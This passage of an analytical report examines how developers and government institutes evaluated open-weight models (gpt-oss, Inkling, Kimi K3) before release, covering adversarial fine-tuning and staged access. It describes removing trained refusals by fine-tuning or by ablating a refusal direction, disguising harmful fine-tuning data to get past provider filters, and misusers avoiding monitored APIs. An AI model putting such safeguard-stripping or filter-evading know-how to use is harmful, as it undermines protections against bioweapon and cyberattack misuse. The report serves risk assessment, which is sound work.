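SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four further tests. On a virology test, the model scored 42.2 after its refusals were removed and 36.4 after the full training, according to the summary of the charts in Wallace and colleagues. The test had only 101 questions, so the drop may be noise. Either way, an attacker would keep whichever version worked best, so a worst-case estimate should use 42.2.

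### Cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The original model never refused the tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the extra training raised the score slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the resulting score was three percentage points below o3's.

The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack requires several linked steps. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero unless they received hints, but OpenAI's model card says that no model succeeded even with hints.

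Web access was of little use. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing helped in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues think that more hacking practice added little because gpt-oss had already trained extensively on tasks that require many steps and tools. Training it on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and having it choose among several possible next steps each added at most four points.

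The challenge scores count a problem as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Someone with the weights can make many more attempts, so the researchers estimated how the score would grow with the number of attempts, *k*:

score = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *α* adjusts for repeated attempts' tendency to fail in the same way. If *p* is 0.1 and the attempts are independent (*α* = 1), 12 attempts give a score of about 72 percent. If *α* is 0.5, the score falls to about 31 percent.

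The researchers estimated that scoring 75 percent on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. An API-only tester could fit the same curve if the provider allowed enough requests.

A good API-only evaluation of a helpful-only version of gpt-oss would probably have come within a few points of the fine-tuned scores in both subjects. This is evidence that the elicitation gap can be small in a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning. But this is only one model, and a developer whose model has had less of this training can't assume the gap is equally small.

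### The two yardsticks

OpenAI first assessed fine-tuned gpt-oss against the company's "High" capability threshold. It had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a model no more capable than o3 should be below High too. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. On the tests run with SecureBio, Wallace and colleagues report that the two models did about equally well on average, and in the summary of their charts gpt-oss is ahead on two of the three tests that have a score for o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either subject.

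The argument depends on the judgement about o3, which was a close call in biology. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short on the newer TroubleshootingBench.

The case for calling gpt-oss safe enough depended heavily on its weakness at troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA, it scored 28.2 percent after fine-tuning, against an expert baseline of 54 percent. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored 25.7 percent, against 36.4 percent for an expert at the 80th percentile. On the long-form threat questions, by contrast, it scored more than three times the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

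The expert baselines are somewhat unclear. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54 percent on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of experts, while OpenAI's model card lists it as the consensus baseline and gives a median of 42 percent. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scores below both.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the best existing open-weight models in biology. On most of the tests, at least one of those models came close to fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three models even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

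### Recommendations from outside reviewers

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the study's researchers. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rather than gpt-oss. According to METR, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

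OpenAI says that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that they had marked as high urgency. It added training data on protocol errors, introduced TroubleshootingBench, and separated failures caused by refusals from other failures. It also declined three high-urgency recommendations:

- **Choosing the best of several attempts in every evaluation.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
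- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** The objection was that ProtocolQA covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information.
- **Measuring how far an open model could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious requests.

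METR had made 17 of the recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of its six high-urgency recommendations implemented and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High threshold, only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through a holistic process. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

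METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, however, it removed a reference in its discussion of the threshold criteria to differences between the draft and the published paper. Outsiders can therefore see that the reviewers improved the fine-tuning and the tests, but can't check how close gpt-oss came to the threshold that mattered.

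### The marginal-risk argument

Suppose that *B* is the best performance an attacker can get from models that are already available, and *C* is the best they can get from a new one. An attacker will use whichever is better, so the new release adds

max(0, *C* − *B*).

If *C* is no higher than *B*, withholding the new model doesn't hinder an attacker, who already has one that is just as good, but it does deprive other people of the model's benefits. OpenAI points to health projects that need a cheap or private model, and to researchers who want to study how to monitor a model's reasoning. On this argument, even modest benefits justify a release that adds almost no risk.

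OpenAI's comparison also overstated the added risk, because the company did not fine-tune the rival models that set *B*. Web browsing alone might have raised *B* considerably. According to the summary of the charts in Wallace and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7 percent on questions that require rare biological expertise, while Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently based on R1 with web browsing, scored 43.1 percent.

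Test scores don't measure everything that makes a model useful to an attacker, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they left out how easy a model is to fine-tune and run. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes. Someone who can't afford the hardware for a larger model has a lower *B*, so a model that is cheaper to run can increase the risk from that person even if it doesn't beat the best open-weight score.

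A deeper problem is that the baseline, *B*, rose while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI concluded from its own further tests that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The model was as dangerous as before, but its marginal risk had fallen because other developers had released stronger models.

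Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for judging later open-weight releases. It raised the best TroubleshootingBench score among the open-weight models tested from 18.4 to 23.0 percent, or to 25.7 percent with fine-tuning. The next developer could match gpt-oss and report no added risk.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed threshold for absolute risk would keep small increases from adding up indefinitely, because a developer could not release a model above it however good the alternatives had become. But outsiders can check that a threshold has stayed fixed only if the developer publishes it, and one company's threshold doesn't bind its competitors.

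A defender of the release could also reply that OpenAI alone can't stop open-weight models from advancing, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking would have remained available even if it had withheld gpt-oss. This is a good argument about a single decision, but every developer can make it by pointing to the others' models. If they all do, the baseline capability of open-weight models keeps rising and no developer is responsible for the total increase.

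Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and for more investment in society's defences. The two tests could then conflict, because a model might be above High and still add nothing to what was already available. Gpt-oss passed both, so its release doesn't show which test OpenAI would follow if they conflicted.

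### What the study leaves open

The fine-tuned scores are still lower bounds on what people can do with gpt-oss. The training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were also basic. Wallace and colleagues point to earlier work in which an AI system did better at hacking by keeping track of its progress and delegating tasks to other agents. Anyone with the weights can try such methods, including ones invented after the release.

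An attacker could also pretrain the model further. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and used only about half of several other biology datasets. It had not cut those other datasets for o4-mini, but Wallace and colleagues found that the two models had similar biology scores. This suggests that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the unused half, though the models may differ in other ways. The researchers did not try restoring the filtered documents, which they say might help more than reinforcement learning did.

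Legitimate users may also do some of an attacker's work. METR's example, which the threat model did not cover, is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. OpenAI itself has built further open-weight models on gpt-oss, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which it recommends for classifying content according to a policy the user supplies.

The researchers did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI tested the original and helpful-only versions in that category, and the researchers argued that further training was unlikely to add much. All the tests reported under "biological and chemical" capability were about biology. The researchers fine-tuned only the larger of the two models.

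Readers have to trust that OpenAI did the fine-tuning well and reported it fairly. The company did not publish the fine-tuned weights or full details of the training, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. Wallace and colleagues later published the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, too late for academic review to affect the release. Outsiders can still check the result by fine-tuning gpt-oss themselves, which they couldn't do with a closed model. If someone gets a much higher score within the assumed budget, OpenAI's estimate was too low, but the company can no longer recall the weights.

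## Staged release from GPT-2 to Inkling

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release and then published the weights in one step. In 2019, fearing misuse, it had released an earlier language model, GPT-2, in four steps over nine months, publishing a larger version each time. Recent proposals also involve releasing in steps, but each step would widen access to the same model.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

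GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full 1.5-billion-parameter version followed on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed for study of risks and benefits as the models grew.

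In August, OpenAI announced that four outside research organisations were studying the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full-size one. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written text. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was fine-tuned. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) examined how extremists might use the model.

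CTEC came closest to testing what people could do with the weights. It fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the models could then produce propaganda for each. A test of the unmodified model could have missed this.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full-size model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full-size model. This was an early marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI had set the baseline itself by releasing the 774-million-parameter model in August. The full-size model scored 0.19 points higher than that model and 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model released in May.

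OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full-size model's text. In August it had estimated that a usable detector would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy, and had said that fine-tuning the model made detection harder.

By the final release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that motivated groups could build such models themselves. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding the larger versions therefore probably slowed people who couldn't train their own more than it slowed skilled groups.

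Although other developers released larger models before November, OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. It had said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan, but its announcement gave no threshold for changing it. The GPT-2 release is therefore an example of a schedule and of outside research, but not of a rule for stopping a release.

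### Staging by size and staging by access

At each step, OpenAI released everything the public needed to run and alter a model, but the model was smaller than the one still to come. In the notation used earlier, the checkpoint *W* changed from step to step, while *M(b)*, the set of things an actor with budget *b* could do, already included fine-tuning. Anyone could test what fine-tuning did to the 355-million-parameter model, but it was uncertain whether the result would hold for a model four times as large.

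When a developer stages a release by access, *W* should stay the same while *M(b)* grows. Users can first prompt the model, later perhaps train it on the developer's servers, and finally do anything they like with their own copy. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, went from a hosted model to downloadable weights. Early users of such a model may be testing the checkpoint the public will get, but with only some of the methods the public will have.

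In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API and did not publish the weights. CTEC had fine-tuned GPT-2 the year before, but it studied GPT-3 by giving it prompts that represented different kinds of extremist narrative. Although GPT-3 was much more capable, CTEC could not test it the way an extremist group with the weights would use it.

Staging releases by size also depends on smaller models being weaker, which is no longer a safe assumption. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published two open-weight models, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, with 276 billion. According to the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the smaller model scored 80.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and the larger one 77.6 percent. The smaller model also did slightly better on several other tests of coding and reasoning,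 but worse on some, including factual recall. Releasing the smaller one first as a cautious trial would have made much of the larger model's ability public.

### The Thinking Machines scheme

Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines in 2025, was at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines wrote after releasing the two Inkling models, describes the company's plan to take the most open option that the evidence supports, learn from it, and then decide whether to go further.

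The table lists the forms of access in the scheme and the company's reasons for them. The last column shows what each form could add to an estimate of the elicitation gap.

| Stage | Purpose | Possible evidence about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limited API access | Selected defenders find weaknesses and patch systems | What skilled users can get by prompting |
| Monitored general access | The provider watches for patterns of misuse | What many users try while they know the provider can see them |
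| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders train models that detect or block attacks | What training on chosen examples adds |
| White-box access | Vetted researchers study how safeguards fail | What changes to weights and internal signals can bring out |
| Open weights | Anyone can run and adapt the model | What everyone else finds, after the developer has lost the power to withdraw it |

Several of these stages are meant to prepare defenders as much as to measure the model. Thinking Machines compares early API access to telling a software company about a security flaw before announcing it. Its example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations early access to the closed model Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare defences. For hosted fine-tuning, it cites a team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws and won a cybersecurity competition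 run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

White-box access is more closely linked to the elicitation gap. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are by studying open weights. They found, for example, that one direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, and that the model stops refusing when this direction is removed. A tester with only an API can see a refusal but can't examine or remove its cause in this way.

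The scheme doesn't fix the order of the stages, guarantee that a model will reach the last one, or include a rule for moving between them. Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence would justify the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes in capability or accessibility should cause a pause, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It says it will publish a more detailed framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions.

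These gaps matter most in the middle of the sequence. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example with a danger threshold of 60, hosted fine-tuning raises the API score from 45 to 52. The scheme is compatible with two different decisions. One developer could treat the result as a pass, since 52 is below 60. Another could conclude that a few days of training had used up nearly half the margin, and that an attacker with months and more data might use up the rest.

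Thinking Machines argues that a model it holds back today may become safe to release once defences improve, which implies that the threshold *T* can rise. The argument is reasonable, since a hacking tool does less damage when organisations have patched the flaws it exploits. But if nobody has agreed how to measure defenders' readiness, a developer could raise the threshold whenever a model came close to it.

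The company also wants the stages to move quickly, because defenders learn little of use from a model that others have already overtaken. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, which would be a long time by current standards. But a faster release gives outside testers less time to collect good training examples, and the quality of those examples can determine how much they learn from fine-tuning.

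### Hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate test

Of the release stages, hosted fine-tuning most directly addresses the weakness of API-only evaluation. Thinking Machines sells it through its Tinker service, where customers supply their own data, training procedure and loss function (the formula that measures how far the model's answers are from what the trainer wants). The company argues that this offers most of the benefits of openness with less risk than releasing the weights for download, because it can monitor customers, keep guardrails in place and revoke access.

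An evaluator could use such a service to train the model to stop refusing, train it on expert solutions to laboratory problems, or reward it for completing hacking exercises. Supervised fine-tuning of this kind recovered most of the hidden ability in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning can undo safeguards used hosted services rather than downloaded weights.

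A result from hosted fine-tuning is still a lower bound. One reason lies in how these services save money. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reports that Tinker uses a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which lets many customers' training runs share the same computing hardware. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If *H* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *n* rows and *n* columns, then the customized model uses

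*H′* = *H* + *PQ*,

where *P* has *n* rows and *r* columns, and *Q* has *r* rows and *n* columns. Training changes only the 2*nr* numbers in *P* and *Q*. For *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent.

This restriction probably matters little for removing refusals or recovering an ability the model already has, since a few good examples can be enough. It may matter more for an attacker who wants to add a large body of knowledge, such as the contents of biology papers that a developer filtered out before training. Someone with the weights can use LoRA or retrain every number in *H*.

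Changes other than fine-tuning, such as merging models or storing the weights at lower precision, can also impair safety. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have studied these much less than fine-tuning. A tester who uses a hosted service can't make these changes unless the provider offers them.

Another problem is that the provider can see the test. It can read the training examples, prompts and answers, and it can reject data that looks dangerous, which may keep the score down. Customers with bad intentions can try to disguise harmful data to get past the filter, and there is not yet a reliable way to detect this.

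Casper and colleagues expect developers to leave fine-tuning data unrestricted when the hosted service is a step towards open weights, so customers would have little reason to disguise their data. Thinking Machines lists the provider's ability to maintain guardrails as one advantage of hosted fine-tuning. The two positions suit different customers, so a provider could keep restrictions for the public and lift them for vetted testers, who would then get results closer to what an attacker could achieve with the weights.

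Even unrestricted hosted fine-tuning has to stop at some point, while people can keep training a downloaded model for years. So the results of hosted fine-tuning, like API scores, can justify withholding the weights more easily than releasing them.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 without a public trial period, though outside organisations had tested it beforehand. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were available on Hugging Face and that customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker from the same day. General API access also began that day. The company released Inkling-Small's weights on 30 July, two weeks after a preview, once it had finished testing the model.

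Thinking Machines ran internal tests in three areas. The first tested what the models knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests in conversation and when the models used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all three areas.

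Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Only FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and weapons. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not say whether FAR.AI could fine-tune the model or only prompt it, so it is hard to judge how much FAR.AI's result adds to an API-only evaluation.

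The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests in the dangerous subjects. It concluded that these helpful-only versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines inferred the lack of uplift from its test suite and describes no trial in which people worked with and without the model.

Thinking Machines presents this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only removing refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss further in biology and hacking. That training added little to gpt-oss, so the omission may not have mattered, but only training Inkling in those subjects would show whether the same is true of it.

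The published figures don't help much with this question. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) contains dozens of scores for reasoning, coding and other general abilities, but its only safety scores come from two tests of how models respond to harmful requests. On FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0 percent on harmful prompts and 95.9 percent on harmless ones, where a high score means the model doesn't refuse needlessly. On StrongREJECT it scored 98.6 percent. The smaller model's scores, in the same order, were 71.6, 96.9 and 98.4 percent.

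These numbers measure the models' trained refusals, which Thinking Machines itself says are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. The tests that bear most directly on release are those of the helpful-only versions in cybersecurity and weapons, but the company gives no scores for them. Readers can't see how much the ordinary and helpful-only versions differed, or which other models the company used for comparison. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) remarks that the model card is much shorter than he expects from American AI companies.

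In March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines also reported doing some on Inkling, but it published mainly its conclusion, while OpenAI published enough scores for outsiders to dispute its interpretation of them.

Independent evidence supports part of that conclusion. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports that Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the highest of any American open-weight model but below the best Chinese ones. A model that trails in general ability is less likely to lead in dangerous ability, although it could still lead in a particular subject.

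The Decoder lists gpt-oss-120b at 24 on the same index, 17 points below Inkling. OpenAI judged in August 2025 that gpt-oss would add little to the biological risk from existing open models, and less than a year later Thinking Machines judged that Inkling would add no material risk either. Both judgements may have been right, because other developers had raised the baseline in between by releasing more capable open models.

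Thinking Machines accepts that staying behind the frontier is not enough, and it also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance through its handling of images and sound. Hardware limits who can run Inkling, since even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory. The compressed version of Inkling-Small, which was released later, needs 180 gigabytes and can run on a single Nvidia B300, so its release made similar general ability available to more people.

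The company has since applied part of its scheme. In November 2026 it launched Inkling 2 Small on Tinker with closed weights, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming. This puts hosted fine-tuning before open weights, as the scheme proposes, but a week gives testers little time. The company also announced the intended date before the tests were complete, and a developer that does this must be willing to delay the release if the results are bad.

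### Sorting models into tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes matching the form of access to a model's risk, without assuming that the model should move towards open weights. Most models could remain openly available. For frontier models that exceed a defined safety threshold but have clear scientific value, developers would offer downloads only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without obtaining the weights. Some models might never qualify for any open tier.

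A verified download is much better for an evaluator than an API, because it allows every test that an attacker with the weights could run. It is also riskier than hosted fine-tuning because a researcher's copy can leak, so Özcan and colleagues would require recipients to meet security standards. Someone must still decide which models exceed the threshold in their proposal. If developers rely on API scores alone, they may place a model in the open tier only because nobody tried to fine-tune it.

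Özcan and colleagues also doubt that developers can make tiers work alone. They compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as potentially high-risk for weapons, with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that did better on combined capability benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk directly. But restricting a model achieves little if another company gives away a similar one, so Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and test methods.

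Casper and colleagues look for technical ways to give users more access than an API but less than a download. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest stays on the provider's server. This gives the user some control while letting the provider cut off the service. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. It is still unknown how much of a large model the provider would need to hide.

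They also discuss locking a model to particular hardware and encrypting it so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Inkling has nearly a trillion. None of these techniques is ready to replace hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage for large language models.

### Whether serious misusers would appear

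Thinking Machines wants monitored public access partly to learn about misuse that may appear once controls are removed. One objection is that people planning serious harm have good reason to wait for the weights, which they could use in private, rather than give the provider a record of their plans.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people want to do serious harm with a model. Each uses the monitored version with probability *q*, and the provider notices each person who does with probability *d*. If they act independently, the chance that the provider sees no serious misuse is

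(1 − *qd*)^*n*.

With 20 such people and a detection rate of one half, the provider has a 60 percent chance of detecting none of them if only 5 percent use the monitored version. If half of them use it, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. A trial with no detections is strong evidence only when *q*, the share who use the monitored version, is high, and a developer lowers *q* by announcing that the weights will be available soon.

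Leaving hosted fine-tuning unrestricted, as Casper and colleagues suggest, answers only part of the objection. Customers would no longer need to disguise their data to get it accepted. They might still avoid the service because the provider could identify them, close their accounts or report them.

GPT-2's staged release partly avoided this problem because each stage made model weights public, so a misuser would gain no privacy by waiting for a later one. OpenAI still saw little misuse, but it could not monitor people who ran the model on their own machines. Offering API access before releasing weights lets a developer observe users better, but makes the most dangerous people less likely to be among them.

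A monitored stage can still reveal careless or opportunistic misuse, and any serious case is a strong reason to delay releasing the weights. Honest customers may also discover abilities that the developer missed, which raises the known lower bound on what the weights can do. The stage also gives defenders useful time, even if no attacker signs up.

To learn about capable attackers, a developer has to recruit people to act like them, as Thinking Machines did when it asked FAR.AI to elicit dangerous capabilities from Inkling. The value of that work depends on the testers' skill, the time they have and how freely they can train the model, not on whether criminals use the API.

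## Kimi K3: a government cyber test days before the weights were published

Skilled outside testers had only a short time to assess Kimi K3 through its API before its weights were published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on its app and API on 16 July 2026. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), set a deadline of 27 July for publishing the full weights. On 23 July the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability. The weights came out on 27 July, or on 26 July according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that compares the architectures of recent models.

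Moonshot had therefore set the release date before the institutes reported anything, and nobody had more than four days to act on their assessment.

### How the institutes reached the model

UK AISI and CAISI did not state how they accessed Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests. They probably used the API, because the public could reach K3 only through Moonshot's own services at the time. But Moonshot was also preparing the release with outside hosting companies and could have arranged another form of access. The institutes report no fine-tuning or other change to the weights, so their results have the same limits as an API-only evaluation either way.

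UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in July 2026, suggests that the institute did not regard this as its normal kind of test. The institute planned to test K3, once the weights were public, on the same basis as two earlier open-weight models, which it had tested without using the developers' own hosting services.

An evaluator may want to avoid a developer's servers because the developer can read the test questions. Moonshot's servers may also have lacked capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The institutes did not give either reason for running fewer tests.

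CAISI's assessment of K3 covered only hacking, whereas its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also covered software engineering, science and mathematics. The K3 assessment therefore doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark, rather than the several it used for other models, so the score had a wider margin of error than theirs.

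It is also uncertain whether the institutes tested the checkpoint that Moonshot later released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the downloadable version, lists scores that match those in the launch announcement, such as 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The match fits an unchanged checkpoint, but the company may have copied the scores without retesting the model.

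### The two hacking tests

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The first milestones are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The model then has to read and write the program's memory freely, and after that take control of what the program does next. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

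The other test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. They gave K3 initial access to the network and ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

The table compares K3 with the leading US models and with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. The decimal figures come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

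| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the US figures on ExploitBench are averages for a group of models the institutes did not name.

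K3 completed none of the attacks, and its score of 32.2 percent came from earlier milestones. This is good evidence that K3 was much weaker than the leading US models at this kind of work, but weaker evidence that it could not produce a full exploit at all. If K3 had a 2 percent chance of success on each flaw, for example, it would still fail all 41 about 44 percent of the time. V8 is also only one piece of software, so a model that fails there may succeed against an easier target.

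The network test somewhat supports that possibility. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one complete attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They add that the simulation is easier than a real network because it has no active defenders or defensive tools and doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and because its designers deliberately built in a path for the attack.

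For marginal risk, the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more than the gap between K3 and the US models, which got most of the attention. The leading US models were closed, and their public versions had safeguards. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and K3 beat it on both tests. The four models that had completed the network attack in earlier testing were all closed. Publishing K3's weights therefore probably added to what an attacker could run privately, even though K3 was far behind the frontier.

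### Why refusals explain little of the gap

The leading US models ran with their system-level safeguards off so that filters would not lower their scores. K3 ran with its safeguards on, but they did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. Safeguards therefore had little effect on the results for either K3 or the US models.

K3 attempted the ExploitBench tasks and failed, so removing its refusals would probably not raise its scores much. If it had refused half of the tasks, its low score would have been as uninformative as gpt-oss's zero on biology questions.

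K3 may have refused some tasks, but the institutes don't report a refusal rate. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, it met occasional refusals and got past them by retrying. Trained refusals may also have lowered the US models' scores a little, which would make the real gap between K3 and the US models larger than reported.

Better agent software might raise K3's scores more than removing refusals would. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with a full record of its earlier thinking, and warns that output quality may become highly unstable if the agent software doesn't pass that record back to the model. The institutes don't say whether their software did. A similar software detail made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

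UK AISI acknowledges that it did not try to optimise its setup for each model when testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and so probably underestimated them slightly. It also notes that a model may stall in a network attack because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan. Software that keeps notes and divides up the work would help with planning, but much less with a missing skill.

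Fine-tuning could address both problems, for example by training K3 on successful attacks, but the gain may not be large. Moonshot says that K3's training already emphasised long and difficult tasks, and extra hacking practice added little to gpt-oss, which had already had similar training. K3 would need to gain 44 points on ExploitBench to match the average of the leading US models.

The finding that K3 trailed those models is therefore fairly secure, even without a test of the weights. It does not settle whether K3 was safe to release, and the institutes' assessment includes no danger threshold for judging that.

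### One success in ten attempts

An attacker can ignore failed attempts and needs only one that works, so K3's single complete attack deserves a closer look. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 10 percent, but ten attempts are too few to measure a rate precisely. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs between two values of *p*. At the lower one, the chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts is only 2.5 percent:

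1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3 percent.

At the upper one, the chance of seeing no more than one success is only 2.5 percent:

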